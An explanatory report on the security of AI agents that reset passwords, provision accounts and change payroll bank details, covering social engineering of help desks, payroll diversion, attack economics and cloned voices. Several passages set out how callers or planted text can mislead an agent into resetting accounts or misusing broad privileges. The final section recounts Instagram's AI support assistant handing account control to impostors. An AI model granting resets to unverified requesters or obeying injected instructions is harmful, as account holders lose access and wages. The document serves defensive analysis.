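# Security of AI agents that handle accounts, passwords and payroll

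## What HR and IT agents do and how they get access

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as those that reset a password or fetch a payslip. Large suppliers of workplace software now sell agents for human resources (HR) and information technology (IT) departments. These agents do routine work such as opening accounts for new staff, restoring access for people who are locked out, answering questions about pay and changing the bank account that receives an employee's wages. Anyone who can direct the agent can misuse it to reset another person's password and log in as them, or to divert that person's salary to a different bank account.

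A few systems come up often. The HR system, such as Workday, holds employee records, pay and bank details. The identity directory, such as Microsoft Entra ID, lists every account and its groups, which largely determine what applications the account can open. Single sign-on (SSO) uses the directory to give staff one login for many company systems. Payroll software calculates each person's pay and sends it to the bank. Employees take IT problems to the help desk, which may be people or software, and it records each problem as a ticket. Many large companies run their help desks on ServiceNow software.

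### One employee, four requests

Helen Marsh, an invented employee, joins a company as a purchasing analyst. Over two years, she or somebody in HR on her behalf makes four requests to the company's agent. The tool names for the bank change come from Workday's *Self-Service Agent Tools*, a list last updated on 4 December 2026. This section describes the other calls in plain words because each supplier names them differently.

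| Request | Systems touched | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| An account on the first day | HR system, identity directory, SSO | read the new worker's record; create an account; add it to the groups for her job; send a first-login link |
| A reset after losing a phone | help desk, identity directory, SSO | find the account; remove the lost phone as a login method; send a password reset link; register the new phone |
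| A change of bank details | HR system, payroll | `add_bank_account`; `update_payment_elections` |
| Removal of access on leaving | HR system, identity directory, SSO, payroll | read the leaving date; disable the account; cancel open sessions; remove group memberships; end pay after the last run |

Creating accounts and granting access rights is called provisioning. On Helen's first day, the agent has only her HR record to go on, so it depends on the identity proofing done when the company hired her. In identity proofing, somebody establishes which real person the new hire is, typically from a passport and an interview. If an impostor got through, the agent will give the impostor a valid account, and no later login check will detect this, because the impostor is the account holder.

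Some onboarding products also set up how a new hire is paid. In Oracle's *Set Up Personal Payment Methods During Onboarding with AI Assistance*, the new hire types in bank details or uploads a cheque, from which the agent extracts the account and routing numbers. The agent then validates the details and creates the direct deposit. Oracle limits this to employees of US legal employers.

Eight months later Helen leaves her phone in a taxi. Her company uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password, and the app that produced her codes was on the phone. She cannot log in, so she rings the help desk. The agent must now authenticate her, which means checking that she is the known account holder she claims to be. Restoring access for someone in Helen's position is called account recovery, and it is awkward because she has lost the usual proof. Suppliers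 still sell agents that do it. *The Official AgentLab Guide*, from the IT automation vendor Resolve, includes one that verifies the requester, resets MFA and enrols a new device.

*Password reset AI voice agent*, a ServiceNow page from August 2026, lists the steps one such product follows. The agent finds out which application the password is for, searches for that application and resolves any ambiguity. It then asks whether the caller wants the reset link by email, by text message or read aloud, and delivers it. None of these steps verifies the caller's identity, so that check has to happen earlier in the call or after the caller opens the link.

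When Helen changes banks, she has already logged in through SSO, so she is authenticated. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether an authenticated requester may have a given action done or see given data. Helen may redirect her own pay and look up her own salary, but not her manager's. In Workday, `add_bank_account` stores her new account, and `update_payment_elections` changes the rule that divides her pay among her accounts. Payroll then pays the new account at the next run. A third tool, `edit_bank_account`, can overwrite the details of an account already on file.

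Deprovisioning is the removal of accounts and rights. Unlike the other requests, it gives the person concerned no reason to check the result, and Helen will not complain if her old login still works. The agent therefore depends on HR to enter the right leaving date. It must disable her password and also cancel her access tokens, which are digital credentials that let their holder use a system without logging in again.

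### Scripted chatbots and agents

Help desks had software that reset passwords before they had agents. The password conversations in ServiceNow's Virtual Agent start when an employee types Reset, Change, Unlock or Password, according to ServiceNow's *ITSM Virtual Agent pre-built LLM topics*. ServiceNow's documentation lists four actions: resetting a password, changing one, unlocking an account and enrolling for future resets. Users can reset a password or unlock an account without logging in, but they must wait 24 hours between resets. A scripted chatbot of this kind follows steps set by a developer and cannot carry out other requests.

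An agent gets a goal and a set of tools. The model reads Helen's message, picks a tool, fills in the details (which account, which phone number), reads the result and chooses the next step, without following a sequence written in advance. If Helen writes that she has lost her phone, has a new number and must approve an invoice by noon, the agent can combine an account recovery, a change of contact details and a help-desk ticket, and it may combine them differently the next day. In its July guide for administrators, Workday (2026) cautions that its Self-Service Agent's responses vary and that the agent's reasoning changes as the company updates it.

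*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, instead distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from agents, which can take action. This distinction is a useful warning about consequences, but it misclassifies the Virtual Agent, which follows a script yet acts on real accounts. Whether the software plans its own steps matters more for security. In a script, a developer has put the identity check before the reset, and nothing the caller says can change that order. An agent with a written instruction to check identity first might skip the check if the caller's story is convincing enough. It is safer to put the refusal outside the model, in the system that receives the tool call. In Sure's example, an agent may draft a change to someone's access rights, but the identity system must not record it until checks on role and policy have passed.

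### Whose authority the agent uses

When an agent makes a tool call to the directory or the HR system, it sends a credential that determines what the system will allow. The agent can use its own account, use a token the requester has granted it, or run inside a workflow that takes on the requester's identity.

A service account is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Workday creates one for every agent that an administrator configures. In what Workday calls ambient mode, the agent works with that account's permissions, usually on a schedule or a trigger. ServiceNow's equivalent is the "AI user". In ServiceNow's *Configure L1 Service Desk Specialist AI Worker from SOW*, the AI worker has a first and last name, a title, a department, a user ID and roles, much like a newly hired employee. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, the reason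 to choose an AI user is that the job needs higher privileges than the requester has. The agent will then succeed despite the requester's lower privileges.

Giving an agent its own account with broad access is convenient but dangerous. If that account can edit every employee's bank details, a misled agent can change anyone's, no matter who is asking, because the HR system checks only the agent's account before accepting the call. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad authority that is misled into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

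Companies cannot simply do without such accounts. Of Helen's four requests, the agent can carry out only the bank change on her own authority. She has no account on her first day, she cannot use her account after losing her phone, and her access must be removed when she leaves. For those three requests, the authority has to come from the agent's own account or from a member of HR or IT staff.

A company could divide the work among several agents whose accounts have limited access. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, using a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments and 300 tasks, including onboarding. Each agent had its own department's tools and its own identity tokens, and the servers rejected any call without a valid token. Many of the models could do the steps within their own role, but they succeeded much less often when a task had to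 pass through several agents. The results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, they suggest why a company might prefer one agent with wide access, which is easier to get working but can do more damage if someone misleads it.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, employees can easily share their own access by accident. If an employee connects an agent to other services with personal credentials, the agent uses that employee's access for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns that this can overshare data or capabilities. In separate guidance, it reserves the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding a support team's phone number, and recommends the user's own login where the company must restrict data to certain people. For example, if a payroll manager builds an agent to answer colleagues' pay questions and leaves the manager's own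 credentials in it, the agent will use the manager's access to answer every colleague.

A delegated token links the agent to the person making the request. To connect an outside agent to Workday, Helen first signs in herself on a login page. A second page asks her to allow or deny the agent access to her account. If she allows it, the agent receives a code and exchanges it for an access token and a refresh token. In the July guide, the access token lasts 60 minutes, and the refresh token can obtain new ones for 24 hours. At each tool call, Workday checks whether Helen belongs to a group that may use this skill of the agent and whether she has permission for the underlying function. If all employees may use the agent but only managers may use the function, the call fails for anyone who isn't a manager.

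A misled agent with Helen's token can therefore send Helen's wages to the wrong bank, but it cannot redirect the finance director's. This is a large improvement on a broad service account, but it does not protect against an impostor who has logged in as Helen. A thief who copies the token can also use it until it expires. In Microsoft Entra, an agent that acts for a signed-in user can exchange the user's token for tokens to other services, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. For agents that work without a user, Microsoft says that an administrator grants permissions to the agent's own identity.

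In the remaining arrangement, Helen does not have to grant the agent access. The platform runs the agent's workflow as though she were carrying it out. ServiceNow does this by default and calls it "dynamic user". The agent takes on the roles of whoever invokes it, though an administrator can narrow them. As with a delegated token, an agent working for Helen has only her modest rights. But if an IT administrator runs the agent on a ticket that Helen wrote, the agent reads her text while holding the administrator's roles.

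In the change notes for its service desk agent, ServiceNow disclosed a defect in the component that orders items and access from the company catalogue. The component had run with every role of the session that invoked it. A privileged user could therefore submit requests with all of those roles, and so could an attacker through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. ServiceNow limited the component to two roles.

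When one ServiceNow agent calls another, the second agent's access check uses the identity the first was running as. If the first runs as an AI user, the second no longer checks Helen's roles.

### What the products do in late 2026

Workday launched its Self-Service Agent in March 2026 with more than 300 skills for HR and finance tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Workday introduces Sana* (2026). More than 11,500 customers received the release, according to Law's *Workday Launches Sana AI Agent Platform to Automate HR and Finance Workflows* (2026). That figure covers companies that could use the wider product, whether or not they had switched the agent on, and doesn't measure how many employees ask an agent about their pay.

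The agent gained more control over pay within months. In the July guide, it could display an employee's direct deposit but had no tool for changing it. In its release notes for 23 October, Workday (2026) documented tools to add and remove bank accounts and update payment elections, and by December the agent could also edit an account. The listed limits on editing concern the worker's employment status and the bank's country. The same agent can update Helen's home address and personal phone number. For managers, Workday's *Self-Service Agent Skills* also lists starting job changes for their direct reports and requesting additions to or deductions from pay. Where a company requires MFA for a task, its administrators must make sure the same restriction covers the groups who reach the task through the agent.

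ServiceNow started with the help desk, announcing in February 2026 a specialist agent for first-line support that provisions access to applications and fixes network problems (SiliconANGLE, *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools*, 2026). TechTarget reported that delivery was planned for the second quarter. By May the company had also announced specialists for HR, finance and legal work and, according to Fortune (2026), was using one on its own IT service desk. The service desk product can handle an incident from first reading to resolution, including requesting software access, and needs no person involved if the customer selects "autopilot". It scores its own proposed answer and passes the incident to a member of staff when the score is low. The score reflects confidence in the fix and does not verify the requester's identity.

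Public sources give the least detail about what agents do when employees join or leave. Rallies' *Workday Debuts AI-Powered Sana ITSM and Travel Agent with Automated Expense Coding*, an item from an investor news feed, describes a Workday agent for IT service tasks "from hire to retire". The agent is due to reach early adopters in the second half of 2026.

Suppliers are connecting their agents to one another's systems. ServiceNow's *Use HCM AI agents for HR Service Delivery Advanced Integration with Workday* covers agents that submit requests in Workday, such as time off or an update to an employee's details. Microsoft's *Set up the simplified Workday integration for Employee Self-Service* links Microsoft's employee agent to Workday through Entra single sign-on. Helen may type a request into one company's chat window, have her identity confirmed through a second company's directory, and see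 the change appear in a third company's records. Each of the three has to rely on the identity established by the one before it.

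## Why attackers want control of accounts and pay

HR and IT agents are arguably attractive targets because they can create accounts or restore access to them, and one such change opens many company systems. Changing payroll details gets an attacker money directly. The people making requests have often lost their usual proof of identity. An attacker who finds a flaw in an agent can also use it repeatedly.

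Most of the evidence comes from attacks on people. Criminals were phoning help desks and redirecting wages before companies gave this work to AI agents, so there is a good record of what control of accounts and pay is worth to a thief. There is less evidence about attackers exploiting the same flaw repeatedly, because a help desk has many staff and a caller may reach a different person each time.

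### Getting an account by asking for it

Okta, a company that sells login software, has tracked one group of payroll thieves since August 2025 under the label O-UNC-034. Diallo (2025), in *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, describes the group's method. A caller phones a company's help desk, poses as an employee and asks for a password reset. With the new password, the caller registers their own second factor on the account, such as an authenticator app or a phone number for text messages, so that they can pass later MFA checks. They then open payroll software such as Workday, Dayforce or ADP and change the employee's bank details.

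Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access or information. Together, the IT and HR agents now on sale can do everything that O-UNC-034 needed, from the reset to the change of bank details.

Thieves were still trying to steal employees' pay by deceiving people in late 2026. In October, someone who knew employees' names called Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and claimed to need help getting into an account, according to WSOC-TV's *Payroll hack attempt targets Mecklenburg County employees* (2026). The county manager wrote to all employees, and the county advised them to check their payroll information. At the time of the report, the station did not yet know whether anyone had lost money. The county had tightened its security by late November, according to WSOC-TV's *Mecklenburg County tightens security after payroll cyber threat* (2026).

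Attackers can also get in without any conversation. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. Such flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the annual study's 19 years. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). HR software has had this problem too. In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters again broke into Oracle PeopleSoft, which many large employers use for payroll and personnel records, despite fixes over the summer, according to Human Resources Director's *Major HR system hacked again as criminals slip past summer fixes* (2026).

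A thief who can break into the payroll software doesn't need to deceive an agent. The first premise is true, but it shows only that agents offer a way in, and other ways may be more common. Social engineering isn't fading, though. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes attackers increasingly using voice calls and other phone-based approaches.

### What one login opens

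Single sign-on gave the O-UNC-034 callers access to more than payroll. Diallo reports that after taking over an account, they also went into Salesforce, which holds customer records; ServiceNow, which holds help-desk tickets; and the email and documents in Office 365 or Google Workspace. Documents and messages can contain more passwords, and a thief with access to the help desk's software could interfere with how it handles requests.

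What an attacker can reach with a login depends on whose it is. Helen Marsh's would give access to purchasing records and her own pay, and a system administrator's would give access to far more. But the caller chooses whom to impersonate, so if an agent is allowed to reset any account in the company, its reset tool is worth as much to an attacker as the most powerful account there.

In July 2025 Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued Cognizant, the IT company that had run its service desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned the desk and asked for credentials, and that Cognizant's staff reset them and handed them over without verifying the caller. It puts the damage at $380 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*. About $50 million of that was the cost of recovering from the attack, and Clorox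 attributes the rest to being unable to ship products to retailers.

The desk was supposed to verify callers through a Clorox system called MyID and notify the relevant people after any reset. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel, Clorox says the caller got past all identity checks twice in one day. Clorox also alleges that Cognizant's staff hampered the clean-up, partly by failing to deactivate certain accounts.

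Cognizant rejects this, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Its spokesman called Clorox's internal security system "inept" in a statement to CRN (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). The suit alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). In March 2026 a California judge threw out the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*), so Clorox still has to prove its account.

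Cognizant's defence is relevant to the second premise as well as to the question of blame. An intruder with a login can only do damage on that scale if the company has few barriers behind it. If Clorox's internal security was as poor as Cognizant says, much of the $380 million comes from what the intruder could do after logging in, and the same reset would have cost a better-protected company much less.

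IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and found a mean cost of $4.99 million per breach. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that attackers used social engineering, such as posing as help-desk staff, in 13% of the attacks, and that these cost $5.23 million on average. O-UNC-034's trick is the reverse of posing as the help desk. The same article reports that thieves took employees' personal data in 35% of attacks. These sums are costs to the victims, and a thief may earn only a small fraction of them.

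### From a payroll change to money

In payroll diversion, an attacker changes an employee's bank details so that the employer sends the wages to the attacker. Someone who steals a customer database still has to find a buyer or extort the owner to make money. Two groups that Microsoft tracks, Storm-2657 and Storm-2755, diverted wages without calling a help desk.

In 2025, a group of attackers known as Storm-2657 targeted American universities. It sent staff emails about an illness on campus, a misconduct report or a change to their benefits. Some of the links led through a Google Docs page to a fake login page, which relayed what the victim typed to the real service and captured the MFA code. Some accounts had no MFA. Once inside a mailbox, the attackers made a rule that hid or deleted messages from Workday, sometimes naming it with only dots or apostrophes to make it less noticeable. They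 enrolled their own phone numbers for MFA. Then they entered Workday through single sign-on and changed the bank account that received the victim's pay. The mailbox rule kept the victim from seeing Workday's notice of the change.

Microsoft counted 11 compromised accounts at three universities, which the group used to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Microsoft doesn't say how many salaries the group diverted or how much money it took. In one organisation, about 10% of the 500 recipients reported the email as suspicious, but this kind of attack can still succeed if one other recipient enters a password. Microsoft stresses that the attackers exploited no flaw in Workday, which they used as the employee would.

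Storm-2755 targeted people across Canada. According to Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755*, it probably used advertisements or manipulated search rankings to put its fake Microsoft login page at the top of the results for searches such as "Office 365" or the typo "Office 265". The page captured the victim's session token, which let the attackers continue the session without another MFA prompt. They kept the session alive with automatic sign-ins about every 30 minutes and renewed it around 5 a.m., when the victim was unlikely to be logging in.

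Next, the attackers searched the company's intranet for words such as "payroll" and "finance", and wrote to HR from the victim's mailbox under the subject "Question about direct deposit". A mailbox rule moved messages containing "direct deposit" or "bank" out of the victim's sight. In the one case where Microsoft confirms a loss, HR replied with instructions for changing the victim's direct deposit details. The attackers signed in to Workday as the victim, followed the instructions and received a pay cheque.

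In that case, HR's reply delayed the thief and required a little more work. The theft did not depend on an agent, but if the company had given its employees one with Workday's bank-account tools, the thief could have typed the request into a chat window without going through HR. The agent would have made the change at once, because the session was valid and it would have treated the thief as the employee.

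A thief who changes an employee's payment details has to wait for the next payroll run, and until then the employer can change them back, which is why waiting periods and notices to the employee are useful. Banks can sometimes freeze the money afterwards. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop payments in 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Speed is essential, but an employee whose notices the thief has deleted may not learn of the theft until the wages fail to arrive on payday. Some thieves bury the notices under other email instead. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Employee Self-Service Websites to Steal Victim Information and Funds* (2025) describes victims receiving thousands of spam emails in a short time.

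Nobody has published a good current figure for wages lost to payroll diversion, and the FBI's list of crime types for 2025 has no entry for it. The nearest is business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated business email to obtain payments. Victims reported 24,768 cases and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, so large company payments must make up most of the total. Victims also reported losing $359.7 million to account takeover in about 4,700 complaints, but the FBI ties that figure to criminals who pose as a bank's support staff.

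The figures for payroll alone are old. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* reports that between January 2018 and June 2019 the bureau received 1,053 complaints about emails that asked HR to change an employee's direct deposit, with losses of $8.3 million. The average loss was $7,904, and the new account was usually a prepaid card. These complaints exclude cases where the thief logged in and made the change directly, as O-UNC-034 and Storm-2657 did, and as Storm-2755 did when its emails to HR failed.

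A few thousand dollars is a modest return for this much effort. Brett Winterford, Okta's head of threat intelligence, says in *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* (Prince, 2025) that "it's only at scale that the economics work." He adds that with a little research, thieves could pick out high earners or people about to receive an exit package. Small thefts may also draw less attention from the police.

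### Callers who have lost their usual proof

Help desks get honest callers, like Helen after she lost her phone, and an impostor only has to sound like one. In one call that Clorox quotes, the intruder says, just as a locked-out employee would, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect."

*Attack on the helpdesk*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how callers pressure helpdesk staff. They say the matter is urgent, warn that the boss will be angry with whoever delays it, or have a baby crying in the background. They also use facts taken from LinkedIn or earlier data breaches. The NCSC knows of several New Zealand organisations that attackers have broken into with similar techniques.

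O-UNC-034 splits its request across two calls, as Winterford described in IT Brew's *Payroll pirates now causing havoc in more industries* (2025). The caller first asks only for a password reset. Later the caller rings back, probably reaches someone else, and explains that the password works but the second factor needs resetting. This second request looks much more ordinary because the caller now has the employee's password. Together, the two resets give the caller the whole account, even though each member of staff granted only one.

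Attackers may not always need skill. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who was not involved in the Clorox case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would require the full transcripts. But if the callers got passwords just by asking, she said, it was negligence rather than social engineering.

This premise holds for account recovery and for a new employee's first day, but a request to change bank details normally comes from someone who has already logged in. Both groups Microsoft describes stole working logins, so they didn't need to claim they had lost anything. Microsoft mainly recommends phishing-resistant MFA, such as a passkey or security key, which would have defeated the groups' fake login pages because a fake page can't capture and reuse the proof of identity. It would also make account recovery a more attractive target, because a thief who can't copy a security key can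 still call and say it is lost.

### The price of an attempt

An invented example helps with the last premise. Suppose a thief makes many attempts to take over employees' accounts and divert one pay cheque from each. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *w* the wages it brings in and *c* what the attempt costs the thief. The average profit per attempt is then

*pw* − *c*

and the thief breaks even when *p* equals *c* divided by *w*. Take wages of $3,000. If each attempt costs $40, perhaps for the time of a person who looks up the employee and makes the call, the thief needs to succeed 1.3% of the time. If software does the work for $2, the thief needs only 0.07%.

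| | $40 per attempt | $2 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed to break even | 1.3%, or 1 in 75 | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000 attempts, 0.5% succeed | $25,000 loss | $13,000 profit |
| 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed | $20,000 profit | $58,000 profit |

The middle row is the most important. The defence stops 995 of every 1,000 attempts in both columns, which makes the crime a waste of money at $40 an attempt but not at $2.

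The break-even success rate depends on how much the thief keeps. With the FBI's old average loss of $7,904, it falls to 0.5% for attempts that cost $40 and 0.03% for those that cost $2. With a $30,000 exit package, a $40 attempt would break even at 0.13%. If banks froze 58% of the diverted wages, the thief would keep $1,260 of each $3,000 and would need to succeed 3.2% of the time at $40, or 0.16% at $2. The share frozen is probably lower, because the 58% covers only cases that reached the FBI's team.

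The thief has to repeat the attack to recover the cost of finding the flaw. Suppose the thief spends $6,500 working out a story that gets an agent to reset an account 0.5% of the time. At an average profit of $13 per attempt, the thief breaks even after 500 attempts. A company with 5,000 employees offers enough targets, but one with 200 doesn't unless the thief tries each employee several times. Twenty-five companies with 200 employees each would also be enough if they all used the same agent and the story worked at every one. It might not, because each company sets its own permissions and connects its own login checks.

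An agent uses the same model and instructions for every caller, so a story that has worked once has a fair chance of working again. Human help desks can also be fooled repeatedly. Clorox says the same criminal succeeded more than once, and O-UNC-034's callers count on being able to call back. But with people, the thief's success depends partly on reaching a careless employee. The same story won't work on an agent every time, because Workday warns that its agent's responses vary, but a thief paying $2 an attempt can afford many failures.

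The company also benefits from the agent behaving the same way in every conversation. It can correct the agent's instructions or tools once, and the correction applies to all later conversations, whereas retraining a help desk takes weeks and misses some staff. Five hundred attempts with the same story also leave a pattern in the logs, so how much attackers make from a flaw depends on how soon someone checks them.

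AI can lower a thief's costs even if the company doesn't use an agent, because criminals can use AI against human staff. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware, and remarks that attackers can now spend thousands of dollars on attacks that cost their victims millions. The FBI's figure is much smaller. It attributes just over $30 million of 2025's business email compromise losses, about 1% of the total, to AI-written emails and cloned voices, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau thinks its AI figures may be too low, and they almost certainly are, since a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never learn it was cloned.

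### Would an agent be stricter than tired staff?

There is a good argument that agents would resist these attacks better than people do. Most of the tricks in the New Zealand list work on human feelings, and an agent doesn't fear a boss or rush to clear a queue of calls before its shift ends. Software can also require every caller to pass the same check before a reset. According to Clorox, its service desk had a sound procedure that staff didn't follow, which is the sort of failure automation should prevent.

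An AI agent that is stricter than the help desk it replaces may still be more profitable to attack. Suppose a help desk has 20 staff, of whom 19 always check and one lets through a fifth of impostors. An impostor who calls at random succeeds 1% of the time. Suppose the agent lets through only 0.1%, and each success gets the thief $3,000 in wages. If each call to the human desk costs $40, the thief loses $10 a call on average. If the agent accepts typed requests and an attempt costs $2, the thief makes an average of $1 per attempt, so the agent is the one worth attacking even though it is ten times as reliable. But if the thief can use a cloned voice to call the human desk for $2 as well, each of those calls earns $28 on average, and the company is far better off with the agent. Which case is more realistic depends on how cheaply criminals can already automate phone calls, and nobody seems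 to have measured that.

Applying a check consistently also helps only if the check is good. According to Reuters, staff in the Clorox transcripts failed to ask for details such as an employee number or a manager's name. An agent that asked for both every time might have stopped that caller, but not one who had looked them up first. The check has to require something an impostor cannot find out, and the system that carries out the reset, rather than the model, has to enforce it.

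Some real employees will fail the identity check because they have lost every means of proving who they are, and the company needs a way to handle them. If the agent passes them to a member of staff, impostors who fail the check will also reach the tired person the agent was meant to replace. An attacker can split the takeover into two calls, one to reset the password and another to replace the second factor. To guard against this, the agent would have to see that the password was reset recently and treat the second request with more suspicion. Software can do that easily if it is connected to the account's history.

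A company needs many trials to find out whether its agent is strict enough. If 100 trial impostors all fail, the company can only rule out a success rate above about 3%, which is far more than a thief needs to break even at either price. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,500, the break-even point at $2 an attempt, the company would need about 4,500 trials without a single success. The trial impostors would also have to behave like real attackers, including changing their story when it fails.

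## Impersonating an employee to obtain a password reset

If Helen Marsh forgets her password after losing her phone, she has no registered proof of identity left. Account recovery is an especially hard case of authentication because an impostor can't provide the password or a code from the phone either, so the help desk can't tell the two callers apart by what they fail to provide.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logins to government services, distinguish account recovery from resetting a forgotten password for someone who can still log in with another registered factor. An agent can handle such a reset at little risk because the other factor identifies the requester. If a company has every employee register a spare security key, it will have fewer account recoveries and can make them slow. NIST expects recovery to be less convenient than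 an ordinary login and accepts that it may involve long waits.

### Personal facts and pressure

Employee numbers, dates of birth and managers' names are weak proof of identity, since an impostor can look them up. An impostor reading from a list may even answer better than the real employee, who has to remember details such as a start date.

An agent that can read HR records may also reveal facts from them. If it asks "Is David Cole still your manager?", an impostor who fails the check can use that name in a later call. It is safer for the agent to pass the caller's answer to separate software that replies only yes or no and limits the number of tries.

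Attackers can get the facts they need directly from employees. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) say that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, targets large companies and the contractors that run their help desks. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of their advisory, the group's members pose as both employees and help-desk staff. An attacker can call Helen posing as the help desk, then use what she reveals to impersonate her in a call to the real help desk.

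Claims of urgency or rank, by contrast, give the listener a reason to skip the proof. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) reports on three men accused of imitating chief executives and law firm attorneys to get employees to wire more than $129 million. Experiments described below show that language models also give in to such claims. A company would do better to ask for more proof when the caller claims a senior position, since a senior person's account usually has more access.

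### Cloned voices

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median participant answered "same person" in 83.3% of trials. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11.1%, so participants weren't just answering "same person" every time.

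*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports a test in which participants judged whether the voices in recordings of scam calls were human or AI-generated. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They tended to accept AI voices that hesitated and breathed, and to reject human voices that sounded monotonous. Staff who listen for a robotic tone may therefore turn away a real employee who is reading her employee number off a card.

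These results may overstate the danger when the listener knows the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used voices its listeners didn't know, and notes that a clone may be less convincing to somebody who knows the speaker well. That could protect Helen's manager, but it does little for a help desk where nobody has heard Helen speak, particularly an outside contractor's. An impostor calling such a desk hardly needs a clone, since any voice of about the right age and accent will do.

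A Gartner survey found that 41% of corporate security chiefs had faced AI deepfake attacks in the previous year (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). The true share could be higher, because a successful deepfake may go unnoticed.

A voice agent that works only from a transcript of the call has no access to the caller's voice, so neither a cloned voice nor a genuine one can affect its decision. A company could add software that compares the caller's voice with a stored recording of Helen, but this would give attackers a reason to make a good clone of her voice.

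### Hijacked mailboxes and phone numbers

A thief who controls Helen's mailbox can write to the help desk from her real address, and can read her old messages to copy her style and find out what she is working on. Storm-2755 approached HR this way. A hijacked chat account is at least as useful when the company's agent works inside the chat service, because the agent may accept whoever is logged in there as the employee. How the agent matches a chat user to an employee record is a separate weakness, which belongs with those involving the credentials that connect systems.

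The same thief will also receive any reset link or code that the company emails to Helen. Sending it to her phone instead only partly solves the problem. Scattered Spider uses SIM swaps, in which an attacker persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, so that the codes arrive on the attacker's phone. If Helen has lost her phone, whoever found it may see the code on the screen.

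### False identities at hiring

An impostor can avoid account recovery by getting hired. In April 2026, two Americans received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for helping North Korean IT workers do this, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Between about 2021 and October 2024, the scheme used the stolen identities of more than 80 people to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. It brought the North Korean government over $5 million.

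The employers sent laptops to what they believed were their new employees' homes. Accomplices in the United States kept hundreds of these laptops in their houses and attached devices that let the workers control them from abroad, so the work appeared to come from a company laptop in the right country. The workers gained access to source code and other sensitive data, and in early 2024 one conspirator took files, including export-controlled technical data, from a California defence contractor.

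Background checks did not reliably stop such hires. In another case, the Justice Department described three defendants who had let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The applications passed video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. A check that each name belonged to a real person with a clean record would have found nothing wrong, because the defendants were real people who had agreed to the scheme.

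Once an impostor has been hired, account recovery checks work in their favour, because the phone number on file and the face in any interview photograph are the impostor's. The company has to catch the fraud at hiring, for example by checking identity documents in person and handing over the laptop at the same meeting. That would have been difficult for a worker in North Korea, though an accomplice who had lent their name could still have attended.

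### The Instagram resets of April and May 2026

The clearest real case of an AI tool giving impostors password resets comes from Instagram, where the victims were consumers rather than employees. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, announced an AI support assistant for people with account problems, according to Tangermann's *Pretty Please*. By 17 April, attackers were using it to take over accounts. Meta discovered this on 31 May and reported that it affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

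Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described a video that the attackers had posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the victim's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the AI assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address and let the attacker use it to set a new password, although the code confirmed only that the attacker could read email sent there.

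The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, which the attackers defaced with pro-Iranian images. They also took short usernames, which they said were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

The figure of 20,225 is probably an upper bound, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported "at least" that many. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count of 37 Nebraskans an upper bound because some of them may have reset their own passwords. Meta had counted users whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor login and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. If it counted the same way nationally, the total is an upper bound too.

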